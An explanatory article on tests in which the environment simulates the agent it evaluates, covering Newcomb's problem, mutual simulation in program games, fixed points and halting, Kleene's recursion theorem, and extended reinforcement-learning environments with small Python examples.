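# Tests That Simulate the Agent Being Tested: Halting, Consistency and Fixed Points

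## What does it mean for a test to simulate the agent it tests?

In a test of a decision-making system, a tester usually sets up a situation, the system responds, and the tester scores the response. In some tests, the tester also runs the system, or a copy of it, to decide the situation. For example, a predictor runs a player's program before deciding how much money to put in front of the player. Two bargaining programs each run the other before making an offer. A company that tests a customer-service chatbot has the same language model play the customer. In each case, the test depends on what the system does, which can in turn depend on the test. This circularity is often harmless, but sometimes the test never finishes, has no consistent result, or has several.

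### Agents, policies and environments

The terms "agent" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent is whatever makes the decisions. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, use the word loosely, for anything from a Python script to a large language model or a hypothetical future AI. The environment is everything the agent deals with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent replies with an action.

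An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action, possibly at random, based on what it has seen so far. For example, a simple thermostat's policy is to heat the room if it is below 19 degrees. A policy also covers situations the agent never encounters. The thermostat's rule still applies at minus 30, even if the house never gets that cold.

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the environment reacts only to the actions the agent takes. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) drops that assumption and illustrates the difference with an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, stepping on a certain button makes spikes appear, and a runner with enough time will learn this. In the strange version there is no button, but spikes appear if the runner would have stepped on it had it been there. To a runner who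 never considers what they would have done, the spikes look random. The paper calls an environment extended if its observations and rewards may depend on what the agent would do in other situations, as well as on what it did.

Nobody can build the strange course for human runners, but it is easy to build for software, because the environment can hold a copy of the agent, show the copy an imaginary button and check how it responds. The copy must be separate. Alexander and colleagues point out that rewinding the course and sending the same agent down a second path gives a different result, because the agent remembers the first path. Kovarik and colleagues add that the agent must be unable to tell the simulation from reality, a condition that is harder to meet in practice. An agent that could tell might behave differently in the simulation, which would then fail to predict what the agent does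 outside it.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example, Newcomb's problem, predates all of this software. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, or left it empty if it expected the player to two-box.

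| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, and taking both pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. However, one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which is the argument for taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this as a conflict between two principles that normally agree, choosing the option that does better whatever the state of the world and choosing the option with the highest expected payoff given that one chooses it. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both.

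One complaint about the puzzle is that it doesn't explain how the predictor is so accurate. If the player is a program, one obvious explanation is that the predictor runs it.

```
def newcomb(agent):
    prediction = agent("one box or both?")   # the predictor runs a copy
    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent("one box or both?")       # the real choice
    if choice == "one":
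        return opaque
    return opaque + 1_000
```

Both calls use the same function and the same input. A deterministic agent always gives the same answer to the same input, so two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. A one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000. Anyone who gets to write the program should therefore write a one-boxer, and defenders of causal decision theory can agree. They may grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act once the prediction has been made.

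So the choice of policy and the choice of action can pull apart, and a little algebra shows how far. Let the agent one-box with probability *p*, and let the predictor run it once. The copy and the real agent make separate random draws, so the opaque box is full with probability *p* whatever the real agent then takes. The average payoff is

1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

Each extra percentage point in the probability of one-boxing adds $9,990 to the expected payoff. Yet for any fixed *p*, taking both boxes on the day pays $1,000 more than taking one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies learning agents in problems with this structure. The paper distinguishes these problems from a version in which the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor can't foresee.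 That version is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the action alone determines the probability of each reward. In a Newcomb-like problem, as the paper defines it, those probabilities also depend on the policy.

### Running an agent, reading its code, sampling its behaviour

The predictor in the program above learns about the agent by running it. This gives a true answer to one question, even one about a situation that will never arise. The run takes as long as the agent takes to answer, and if the agent never answers, the predictor never finishes.

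A test can also read the agent's code without running it. The simplest way is to compare texts. Kovarik and colleagues describe a well-known program that cooperates with another program exactly when the other's source code is identical to its own. This involves no simulation, so it can't loop, but two programs that behave identically fail the comparison if their code differs by a single space. A more sophisticated reading could in principle reveal more than a run does, such as the exact probability that an agent one-boxes. Bell and colleagues note that extracting such probabilities may not be feasible in practice, even with the full code.

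An observer can always estimate an agent's action probabilities by watching many of its decisions and counting. This doesn't require access to the agent's code, and sometimes it doesn't require a deliberate test. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Other drivers learn from experience or the news that the cars rarely take risks, and start cutting them off; there are reports of human drivers bullying cautious cars. The drivers respond to the car's policy, which they have estimated, as well as to what the car does in front of them.

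The kind of access a predictor has to the agent can determine whether a test has a best policy. Suppose a predictor reads off the agent's exact probability *p* of one-boxing and fills the opaque box whenever *p* is above one half. An agent with *p* = 0.51 earns $1,000,490 on average, and one with *p* = 0.501 earns $1,000,499. Lowering *p* towards one half always earns a little more, but at exactly one half the box is empty, so no policy is best. If the predictor instead runs the agent three times and goes by the majority, the chance of a full box is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This chance varies smoothly with *p*, and a best policy exists, which is to one-box about 99.98 per cent of the time. Bell and colleagues work mainly with payoffs that vary smoothly in this way, partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they think sampling makes smoothness realistic.

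### When the simulation runs both ways

Newcomb's predictor runs the agent, and the agent does not run the predictor. This is one-way simulation. Mutual simulation, in which each of two or more programs runs the others before it answers, needs a setting with more than one decision-maker, and the standard one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, row player first, are these:

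| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses the usual names, calling 5 the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. According to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, these values are the most common in the literature. They also satisfy a condition that matters in repeated play. Two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

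A player scores more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Yet each player gets 1 there, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

The dilemma is closer to Newcomb's problem than it looks. Suppose the two players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Each player's choice is then excellent evidence about the other's, without causing it, and David Lewis observed in 1979 that each twin therefore faces a Newcomb problem. With programs, the likeness can be exact, and a player need not rely on likeness at all when it can run the opponent and look. A natural idea is to do to the other program whatever it would do to you:

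```
def mirror(opponent):
    return opponent(mirror)
```

In a program game, players submit programs that receive one another's source code and then act for them. Against a program that always cooperates, `mirror` cooperates and both players get 3. Against one that always defects, it defects and both get 1. It seems to reward cooperation and avoid exploitation, as one would want. But if both players submit `mirror`, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so no call ever returns. Each program halts against many other opponents, so the problem comes from pairing them.

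### Predictions that come true

Another way to analyze this circularity is to ignore how long the computation takes and ask which results would be consistent. Suppose a city publishes a forecast each morning of how many cars will cross a bridge that day, and drivers read it. Some drivers avoid a crowded bridge, so if the forecast is *x* cars, 8,000 − 0.6*x* cars cross. If the city forecasts 8,000 cars, 3,200 cross. If it corrects the forecast to 3,200, 6,080 cross. The only forecast that comes true is 5,000.

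The number 5,000 is a fixed point of this function, meaning that the function maps it to itself. In a test that simulates its agent, the function takes a prediction and returns what the agent does when the test acts on that prediction, so a fixed point is a prediction that comes true when the test acts on it. Newcomb's problem in its usual form has exactly one fixed point if the agent is deterministic, because the agent chooses without seeing the prediction or anything that depends on it, and so makes the same choice whatever the prediction was.

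If the opaque box is made of glass instead, the agent can infer the prediction, since a full box means that the predictor expected one-boxing. Suppose the agent takes both boxes when it sees the million and only the glass box when that box is empty. It then two-boxes if the predictor expects one-boxing and one-boxes if the predictor expects two-boxing, so there is no consistent outcome, even though every computation finishes promptly. In this case, the predictor can avoid the contradiction by filling the box with probability one half. The agent then one-boxes half the time, and a forecast of "one half" is correct.

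If the agent's rule is reversed, so that it one-boxes when it sees the million and two-boxes when it doesn't, either prediction will be correct. The agent's policy doesn't determine whether it leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000; that depends on how the predictor chooses between the two predictions. The `mirror` program has this problem as well as its endless loop. When it meets itself, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are each consistent with its code, and the run never gets far enough to select one.

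Such a test can fail in three ways: it does not halt, it has no consistent outcome, or it has several consistent outcomes.

### A model that plays its own customer

In AI evaluation, the agent is often part of its own test in a milder way. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes having a language model play the user as standard practice in large-scale testing. Sometimes that model is also the one being tested. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as customer-service agents in retail, airline and telecom tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer throughout and was also one of the four agents, so in its own runs it played both roles. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of these tasks on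 a single attempt.

This fits the description of an extended environment, because the messages the agent receives depend on what the same model would do in the customer's situation. Neither role runs the other inside its own reasoning, so the regress of `mirror` does not arise. However, the score mixes the model's behaviour in the two roles. When Barres and colleagues had people check conversations between GPT-4.1 and itself, the simulated customer made mistakes in 40 per cent of the retail conversations and 16 per cent of the telecom ones. The mistake made the task impossible to complete in 12 per cent of the retail conversations and 6 per cent of the telecom ones, and the failure counted against the model in the agent's role.

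The little evidence there is doesn't show that a model does better when it also plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on an earlier version of the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-4o also played the customer, it was 67.8 per cent, near the bottom of that range.

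## When does such a test halt with exactly one outcome?

Whether a test finishes doesn't determine whether it has a consistent outcome. Newcomb's problem with a glass box can finish without a consistent outcome. A test can also have exactly one consistent outcome and run forever without reaching it.

### When only the environment runs the agent

One-way simulation halts under mild conditions. If the agent is total, meaning that it halts with an answer on every input, and the environment calls it a finite number of times and does a finite amount of work in between, then the test's running time is a sum of finitely many finite times. The `newcomb` program makes two calls, so an agent that takes three seconds to answer makes the test last a little over six. If the agent is deterministic, the test also has exactly one outcome, because each step determines the next. If the agent randomises, each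 outcome has exactly one probability.

A test can run forever even if the agent always answers. For example, an environment that tries imaginary situations until it finds one in which the agent two-boxes will never stop if the agent always one-boxes. It is also hard to check that an agent is total, meaning that it halts on every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. In practice, a tester can make any agent total by cutting it off after a fixed time and recording a default answer.

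### When the agent runs the environment back

An obvious way to write an agent is to have it work out what each action would pay and take the better one. Suppose it does this by running the environment, and the environment still contains a predictor that runs the agent:

```
def payoff(choice):
    prediction = agent()              # the predictor runs the agent
    opaque = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
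    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1_000

def agent():
    if payoff("one") > payoff("both"):   # the agent runs the environment
        return "one"
    return "both"
```

The calls then go like this:

```
agent()
  payoff("one")
    agent()
      payoff("one")
        agent()
          payoff("one")
            ...
```

The call to `payoff("both")` never begins. Python raises an error after about a thousand nested calls, and a bigger machine would only postpone it. Neither function looks faulty alone, and each would finish at once if the other returned a value.

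Yet a person can solve this problem on paper. `payoff("both")` is $1,000 more than `payoff("one")` whatever `agent()` returns, so the agent must return "both". The only consistent outcome is that the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent two-boxes, leaving with $1,000. The program can't reach this answer because it must evaluate `agent()` before comparing the two payoffs, even though the comparison comes out the same for either value.

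### Prediction and action as two equations

The paper solution ignores the order of the calls and treats the program as a pair of equations. Let *p* be the prediction, *a* the action, and *f* the agent's rule for responding to a prediction. Then

*p* = *a* (the prediction is correct),

*a* = *f*(*p*) (the agent follows its rule).

Putting the second into the first gives *p* = *f*(*p*), so the consistent predictions are the fixed points of *f*. With two actions there are only four possible rules.

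| Agent's rule | Response to "one" | Response to "both" | Consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one | one | "one" |
| Always two-box | both | both | "both" |
| Copy the prediction | one | both | either |
| Do the opposite | both | one | none |

With two actions, only an agent that ignores the prediction gives exactly one consistent prediction. With more actions, a single consistent prediction is still not the default. If there are ten actions and each prediction leads to an action picked at random, the chance of no consistent prediction is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance of exactly one is about 39 per cent, and the chance of several is about 26 per cent. Agents are not picked this way in practice, but a designer who wants a unique outcome has to arrange for it.

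Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, objects that the copying rule is not an algorithm, although it sounds reasonable in words. His example is a player in the prisoner's dilemma who explains, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", where C is cooperation. Two players who both follow this rule are in the same position as `mirror` facing itself.

The opposite rule can look as if it needed free will, or at least a stubborn person, but one line of code is enough. Nor is such an agent unpredictable to everybody. If the predictor announces "one", an onlooker who knows the rule can write "both" in a sealed envelope and be right. Only a prediction that reaches the agent defeats itself. (A predictor that may answer with a probability has a way out here too, which a later section takes up.)

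### Why running the program returns no answer

The two equations turn into two programs if the predictor finds *a* by running the agent and the agent finds *p* by running the predictor. For the copying agent, they are as short as programs get:

```
def predict():
    return act()

def act():
    return predict()
```

If both functions returned "one", both definitions would hold, and the same goes for "both". Running either function returns nothing at all. To see why, it helps to look at a recursive program that does work:

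```
def factorial(n):
    return 1 if n == 0 else n * factorial(n - 1)
```

We can count "no answer" as a possible value and start by assuming that every call gives no answer. `factorial` still returns 1 for input 0, because that case makes no further call. Using this result, the program can answer for input 1, then use that answer for input 2, and so on. Every input gets its answer after finitely many steps, and these are the same answers that a computer finds by running the program.

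The same procedure applied to `predict` and `act` starts with no answer and gets no answer back at every stage. Computer scientists call the result the least fixed point of the definition. It is a fixed point because feeding it back into the definition changes nothing, and it is the least because it contains only the answers that the calls force. Any other solution contains those answers and adds more. Running the code computes the least fixed point, so it never returns "one" or "both" for the copying agent, since nothing in the code favours either.

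If "no answer" counts as a third value, the copying agent has three fixed points, the agent that compares its payoffs has two ("both" and "no answer"), and the opposite agent has one ("no answer"). All three programs run forever, so an observer who sees only that a test has hung can't tell whether it had several consistent outcomes, one, or none.

Recursion halts when each call brings the chain closer to a case that needs no call, as *n* − 1 does in `factorial`. Two programs that simulate each other can also halt if they pass down a decreasing counter and return a default when it reaches zero. (Ending the chain at random also works, and has advantages described in a later section.) The counter always produces an answer, but the answer may not be a solution. If `act` does the opposite of what `predict` returns, the default flips once for each round of simulation, so whether the agent one-boxes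 depends on whether the counter started odd or even. The copying agent returns the default unchanged, so the choice of default determines the outcome.

### No predictor is right about every program that can run it

Perhaps a cleverer predictor could do better by studying the agent's code instead of running it. There is a limit to this too, and the proof is a version of Turing's diagonal argument, in which one builds a case to disagree with whatever a given procedure answers. Let `predict` be any program that takes another program and returns a forecast of its output. Then write:

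```
def contrary():
    if predict(contrary) == "one":
        return "both"
    return "one"
```

If the forecast is "one", `contrary` returns "both". If the forecast is anything else, including "this program will never halt", `contrary` returns "one". If `predict` never finishes, it makes no forecast. So for every predictor, there is a program that can run it and for which it gives either a wrong forecast or none.

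The argument shows only that each predictor is defeated by at least one program, which has to run the predictor and then contradict its prediction. It doesn't apply to programs that ignore the predictor's result or can't run the predictor.

Rubinstein gives several results of this kind for machines that receive a description of their opponent as input. One machine halts exactly when its opponent does and always gives the same output. No opponent can correctly predict another machine, because whenever the opponent halts with an output, this machine halts with a different one. When these two machines face each other, neither halts. If either did, both would halt, and their outputs would have to be both equal and different. Both guarantees still hold, because neither requires a machine to halt when its opponent doesn't.

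### What Kleene's recursion theorem supplies

The program `contrary` can refer to itself because Python functions have names, but the logician Stephen Kleene proved that self-reference is possible in any general programming language. By his recursion theorem, any mechanical way of turning programs into other programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. It follows that a programmer can always write code that uses its own full source text.

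Rubinstein shows how to build a machine that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The machine can't contain a copy of its whole text, because the whole text is longer than any part of it. Instead, it has four commands. The first writes the text of the other three onto the machine's tape. The second checks that the opponent also has four commands and that the last three match the tape. The third checks that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write that same text. The fourth cooperates if both checks succeed and defects otherwise. The machine thus uses the stored text twice, to check the opponent's last three commands and to check the text quoted in its first.

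Soares and Fallenstein (2014) need the same trick in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for a decision procedure that takes a description of its own algorithm as an input. They note that this looks circular but is possible.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that a self-referring program exists, but not that it halts. For example, one transformation turns any program into "run that program, then return the opposite". By the theorem, some program behaves exactly like its own reversal. That program can't return "one" or "both", because its reversal would return the other answer, so it must run forever. The theorem therefore makes `mirror` and `contrary` legitimate programs, but it doesn't determine what they return, even when two answers are consistent.

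### Game theorists' attempts to build a rational player

Economists met the same circularity when they asked what it would take to compute a rational move. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) complained that one could easily name ten rival definitions of equilibrium for sequential games, each with a serious case behind it. In the second part, Binmore (1988) explored what modelling the players as computing machines involves. Rubinstein credits many of the ideas in his treatment to Binmore and to Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*.

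In Rubinstein's version, each player is a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each machine receives a full description of the other and then names an action. A rational machine would always name a best response to the other's action. The naive design simulates the opponent to find its action and then picks the best reply, but two machines built this way simulate each other forever. Because a game needs an action from each player, Rubinstein gives each machine a default action that applies if it never halts.

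This default turns out to decide whether a rational machine exists. Rubinstein's example is the Battle of the Sexes, a game for two people who want to do the same thing but disagree about which:

| | Other player picks *a* | Other player picks *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Pick *a* | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pick *b* | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both players default to *b*. A machine that runs its opponent and copies the result then always plays a best response. If the opponent halts, their actions match. If the opponent runs forever, so does the copying machine, and their actions still match because both default to *b*. An opponent designed to do the opposite sends both machines into a loop, so both again play *b*.

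Now suppose the row player's default is *a* and the other player's is *b*. An opponent that runs the row player's machine and does the opposite always wins. If the row player's machine halts, the opponent picks the other action, and if it doesn't, the defaults apply, which are different. So no machine for the row player is a best response to every opponent. Rubinstein's general rule is that if the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a machine that always plays a best response.

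The default applies to a machine that never halts, but a tester cannot confirm by waiting that a machine will never halt. In a real test, the tester can only apply the default to a machine that has not halted yet.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, finds that rational play is possible when games are restricted to a natural subset of solvable games and opponents to those whose algorithms are themselves rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other collections of games and opponents, but each collection needs its own algorithm.

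The problem also arises in repeated games. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, studied repeated games in which later rounds count for less, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that a Turing machine can play some strategies to which no Turing machine can play a best response.

Rubinstein doubts that these impossibility results matter much for the study of limited reasoners. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time and on the machine's size and ability to compute and observe. That seems right for most practical tests, where the tester picks the opponents and none of them is built to defeat the agent.

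### Removing the circle by fixing the question

The glass-box version of Newcomb's problem, often called transparent Newcomb, shows how a designer can get exactly one outcome against any agent at all. The contradiction arose because the forecast affected the very choice it was meant to predict. In Gary Drescher's formulation of the puzzle, the predictor asks about one particular situation instead, and the simulated agent always sees a full box:

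```
def transparent_newcomb(agent):
    prediction = agent("the glass box holds $1,000,000")
    glass = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent(f"the glass box holds ${glass:,}")
    return glass if choice == "one" else glass + 1_000
```

The first call now takes a constant input. The prediction depends on the agent's policy, the contents of the box depend on the prediction, and the real choice depends on the contents, but the prediction does not depend on the real choice. The program calls the agent only twice, so it halts for any total agent, and each deterministic policy has one payoff. A designer could equally well show the simulated agent an empty box.

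| Agent's policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the glass box, full or empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take only the glass box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both if full, only the glass box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both, full or empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent in the third row, which had no consistent outcome before, now does worst under one question and best under the other. The designer's choice of question therefore affects what the test measures, and two testers who both call their test "transparent Newcomb" could rank the same agents in opposite orders.

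This solution also changes what counts as a correct prediction. When the predictor asks about a full box, the agent in the third row answers "both", then finds the box empty and takes only that box. The prediction correctly describes what the agent would have done with a full box, but not what it did. The test avoids the contradiction because *p* = *a* no longer has to hold.

### Limits on time

Real programs have limited time, which rules out some of the circles above. A program that simulates another step by step to the end takes at least as many steps as the other. If two programs each try to simulate the other to the end and then do further work, at most one can complete its simulation, because otherwise each would take longer than the other.

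Philosophers had this argument about people in the 1960s. Michael Scriven claimed that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even in a deterministic world and for a predictor with perfect knowledge. He argued that someone who wants to avoid prediction could duplicate the predictor's calculation, see the result and do something else. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that this argument relies on a hidden premise that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, so there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both.

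Lewis and Richardson grant that for any predictor there could be an avoider that outlasts it, and for any avoider a predictor that outlasts it. This does not mean that both can finish when they face each other. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction, and the prediction succeeds. If only the avoider finishes, the predictor can only guess.

Scriven's claim still fails if the avoider has unlimited time, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other eventually could as well, and the hidden premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops. This does not affect the diagonal argument, in which the troublesome program is also chosen after the predictor. Lewis and Richardson reject only the idea of a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict.

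A test with a time limit halts, but an agent with more time doesn't always do better. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs the agent for at most 1,000 steps and fills the opaque box only if the agent answers "one" in that time. An agent that answers "one" after ten steps gets $1,000,000. A second agent has a million steps and uses some of them to run the predictor, to find out what is in the box before choosing. The simulated predictor runs a copy of the agent, which runs a copy of the predictor, and so on, until the 1,000-step limit stops all the copies. The agent learns that the predictor got no answer and left the box empty, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

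Everything here halts and there is exactly one outcome, but the more powerful agent gets a thousandth of what the simpler one gets. The result also depends on what the predictor does by default when time runs out. If it filled the box, the second agent would find this out, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

Drescher described a purer form of the problem, in which the predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions instead of running the agent. The agent, meanwhile, has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. After doing so, it regards the contents of the box as settled, and taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. A predictor that understands this much about the agent leaves the box empty, so the agent does worse than it would have without the simulation, even though the simulation is accurate.

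Soares and Fallenstein use a game from Vladimir Slepnev to make the same point. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The program can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows this, reasons that the program will adapt to whatever number it foresees, and writes 9. The program foresees the 9 and writes 1, which is its best reply. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that predicting better can harm an agent.

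One remedy is for the agent to settle its choice in few enough steps for the weaker party to follow, and only then use its remaining time. The first agent in the 1,000-step test does only this. But the remedy can't apply to every weak predictor. The weakest possible predictor is a single line of code that leaves the box empty whatever the agent is like, so an agent facing it should take both boxes. A time limit does not determine how much a predictor has to understand before an agent should treat its own choice as affecting the prediction.

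Time limits are also harder to impose when the predictor and the agent are in the same simulated world and share its clock and memory. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* sketches such a world and suggests giving the predictor ten turns for each of the agent's turns. With this fixed speed advantage, the predictor can get ahead of an agent that would halt anyway, but it can't finish an endless regress. The paper leaves open how the predictor could run the agent without getting stuck in a loop, and mentions placing the predictor outside the world as a fallback.

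## How are environments that run copies of the agent built?

To build an environment that runs a copy of the agent, a designer must choose what situation to put the copy in and make sure it does what the original would do there. Alexander and colleagues had to solve both problems to build their extended environments, and they published a library of examples as open-source code. All the examples use one-way simulation, so they halt with any agent that always answers.

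### The agent as an input

Let *x* stand for a percept, which is a reward together with an observation, and *y* for an action. A history is a sequence *x*₁*y*₁*x*₂*y*₂… and an agent is a function π that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. An ordinary environment is a function μ that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next percept:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = μ(*x*₁*y*₁…*x*ₙ*y*ₙ).

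An extended environment takes the agent as a second input:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = μ(π, *x*₁*y*₁…*x*ₙ*y*ₙ).

An extended environment can compute how the agent would respond to any history, whether or not that history happened. The agent still receives percepts and returns actions, so a tester can run a standard learning program in an extended environment even though nobody designed the program for one.

### Rewards for ignoring rewards

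In the Ignore Rewards environment, the agent sees the same observation on every turn. After each action, the environment takes the history so far, changes every reward in it to 0, and computes what the agent would have done in response. The agent gets +1 if its real action matches this hypothetical one and −1 if it doesn't.

Take a very simple agent that starts by going left, repeats any action that has just earned +1, and otherwise switches.

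| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real action | left | left | right | right | left | left |
| Action if all rewards had been 0 | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| Reward | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

On turn 2 the agent goes left again because going left has earned it reward. It would have switched if the rewards had been set to 0, so it loses a point. The pattern repeats, and the agent averages zero. An agent that always goes left gets +1 on every turn without learning anything.

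Alexander and colleagues find something paradoxical about an agent in this environment that guesses the rule and deliberately ignores rewards for as long as they fit its guess. They summarize its position as "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so." It is hard to say in English whether such an agent ignores rewards, but the formula gives an answer on every turn. The agent's score depends on what it would have done if all the rewards had been 0, in which case it would have had no evidence for its guess.

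The English description also doesn't specify what the altered history should contain, and the choice matters a good deal. Ignore Rewards keeps the agent's real actions and changes only the rewards. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, describes a variant in which the copy plays a separate game with zero rewards and picks its own actions throughout.

### A button that is better left alone

In Tempting Button, the agent wanders through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's real action makes no difference. The environment changes the latest observation to "there is a button", computes what the agent would do, and pays accordingly:

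| | Agent pushes, or would push | Agent doesn't push, or wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Button (25% of rooms) | +1 | −1 |
| No button (75% of rooms) | −1 | +1 |

An agent that always pushes the button averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes it averages 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5. Yet whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it earns a point and has no bad consequences, then or later. As in Newcomb's problem, the best policy includes an action that looks worse at the time.

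Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this environment for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates how much each action is worth after each observation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO also use neural networks, but they adjust the policy directly. An agent that pushes with probability *q* in both real and imagined rooms with a button gets an average reward of 0.5 − *q*. The last column gives the rates of pushing calculated from the scores with this formula.

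| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin would average zero, so all four did worse than chance. They had learned to push the button because the rewards in rooms with a button reinforce pushing it.

The same kind of learner does well in Alexander and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent plays again and again and a copy with identical training makes the prediction. Standard learners soon take only the opaque box. The copy always does what the learner does, so one-boxing always earns more, and ordinary trial and error finds this out. In Tempting Button, the benefit of not being a pusher arrives in other rooms, where it doesn't depend on what the learner does. (Both environments fall within the narrower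 class that Bell and colleagues study, because the imagined history differs from the real one in at most the latest observation. The next section looks at what learners settle on there.)

### Training a copy on an altered history

The formula for an extended environment is too slow to run as written, because the histories keep growing. Practical learning agents use one function to pick an action for the current observation and another to update their memory after each turn, for example by adjusting a neural network, so they don't reread their whole history before each action. To find out what such an agent would do after a different history, the environment has to train a copy of it on that history, because training the real agent would change the behavior being tested.

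Alexander and colleagues therefore give the environment an agent class, a template from which a program can make any number of untrained agents. The environment makes one copy at the start, keeps it, and trains it a little on every turn. A slightly simplified Ignore Rewards looks like this:

```
class IgnoreRewards:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()              # a fresh, untrained copy

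    def start(self):
        return 0                         # the only observation

    def step(self, action):
        hypothetical = self.copy.act(0)
        reward = 1 if action == hypothetical else -1
        # old observation, real action, reward set to 0, new observation
        self.copy.train(0, action, 0, 0)
        return reward, 0
```

The copy trains on the real agent's actions but always with a reward of 0, so at every turn its memory reflects the altered history. Each turn requires one extra action and one extra training step, however long the game has lasted.

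This shortcut works only if each new event goes at the end of the altered history, as it does in the real one. In Reverse History, the agent gets +1 for acting as it would if everything so far had happened in the opposite order, so the newest event goes at the start of the copy's history. Learning usually depends on the order of events, so the environment can't add the new event to a copy that has already trained on the others. It has to make a new copy every turn and train it from the beginning. Over 100,000 turns, that takes about five billion training steps instead of 100,000. An environment based on déjà vu has a similar problem, because it inserts events into the middle of the history. Alexander and colleagues had feared that many of their environments couldn't be adapted to the faster method, but they converted all of the original 25 except these two.

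A designer can change the copy as well as its history. One environment halves the copy's learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes an agent's behaviour. It then rewards the real agent for acting like the copy. In another environment, called Crying Baby, the agent plays a parent who decides whether to feed a baby, and the copy plays the baby. The parent gets +1 when the baby laughs and −1 when it cries. The baby gets +1 when it is neither hungry nor overfed, and it learns when to laugh or cry.

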